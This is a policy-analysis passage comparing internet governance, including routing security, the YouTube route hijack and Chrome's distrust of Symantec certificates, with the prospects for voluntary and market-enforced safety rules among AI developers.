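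The internet's core protocols need no outside enforcement, because a network that abandons them cuts itself off. An AI developer that ignores a common safety rule can still train and sell its model, and may reach the market sooner. The success of the core protocols is therefore poor evidence that AI developers would adopt common rules voluntarily.

Routing security is a fairer comparison, since a network can neglect it and stay connected. Voluntary norms produced slow and uneven progress on routing security, mostly through measures that protect the network adopting them. Such norms may achieve even less in AI, because a frontier developer that delays a release may lose its lead, whereas a network operator loses little to its competitors by publishing a certificate.

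Routing mistakes are also easier to see and undo than AI mistakes. RIPE NCC collects route announcements from networks around the world and lets anyone search them, so outsiders could trace the false YouTube route to Pakistan Telecom. There is no comparable public record of what AI agents are doing. PCCW Global could end the YouTube outage by withdrawing one route, but nobody can withdraw a model's weights after a leak or an open release. Trial and error by independent operators is tolerable when a mistake lasts two hours. This argument supports letting AI developers experiment with models they host and can switch off, but not with releases they cannot reverse.

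One reply is that other companies could make common safety rules a condition of doing business. Browser makers already have this power over companies that issue website security certificates. When Google concluded in 2017 that Symantec had issued certificates improperly, it announced that its Chrome browser would stop trusting them, and Symantec sold its certificate business. Routing security may be moving in the same direction. SIDN Labs' *MANRS+* describes a prototype that measures whether a network applies the controls required for a stricter tier of the scheme. A large customer could require that tier in its contracts.

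In AI, hospitals and banks could buy only from developers that passed an independent audit. Insurers could charge other developers more, and cloud providers could refuse to rent them computers. Cloud providers have the most leverage because few companies can supply enough computing power to train a frontier model. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon also develop AI models, so they would be policing their competitors, and a developer with its own data centres would not need to rent from them. People who download an open-weight model need no contract with its developer.

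Buyers and insurers would also care mainly about their own losses. A bank wants an AI system that does not leak its customers' data, but it has little reason to pay extra for one that criminals cannot use against a hospital. Similarly, few customers choose an internet provider because it blocks forged traffic aimed at strangers. Insurers would price the risk to third parties only if the law made developers pay for that harm and required them to carry enough insurance to cover it.
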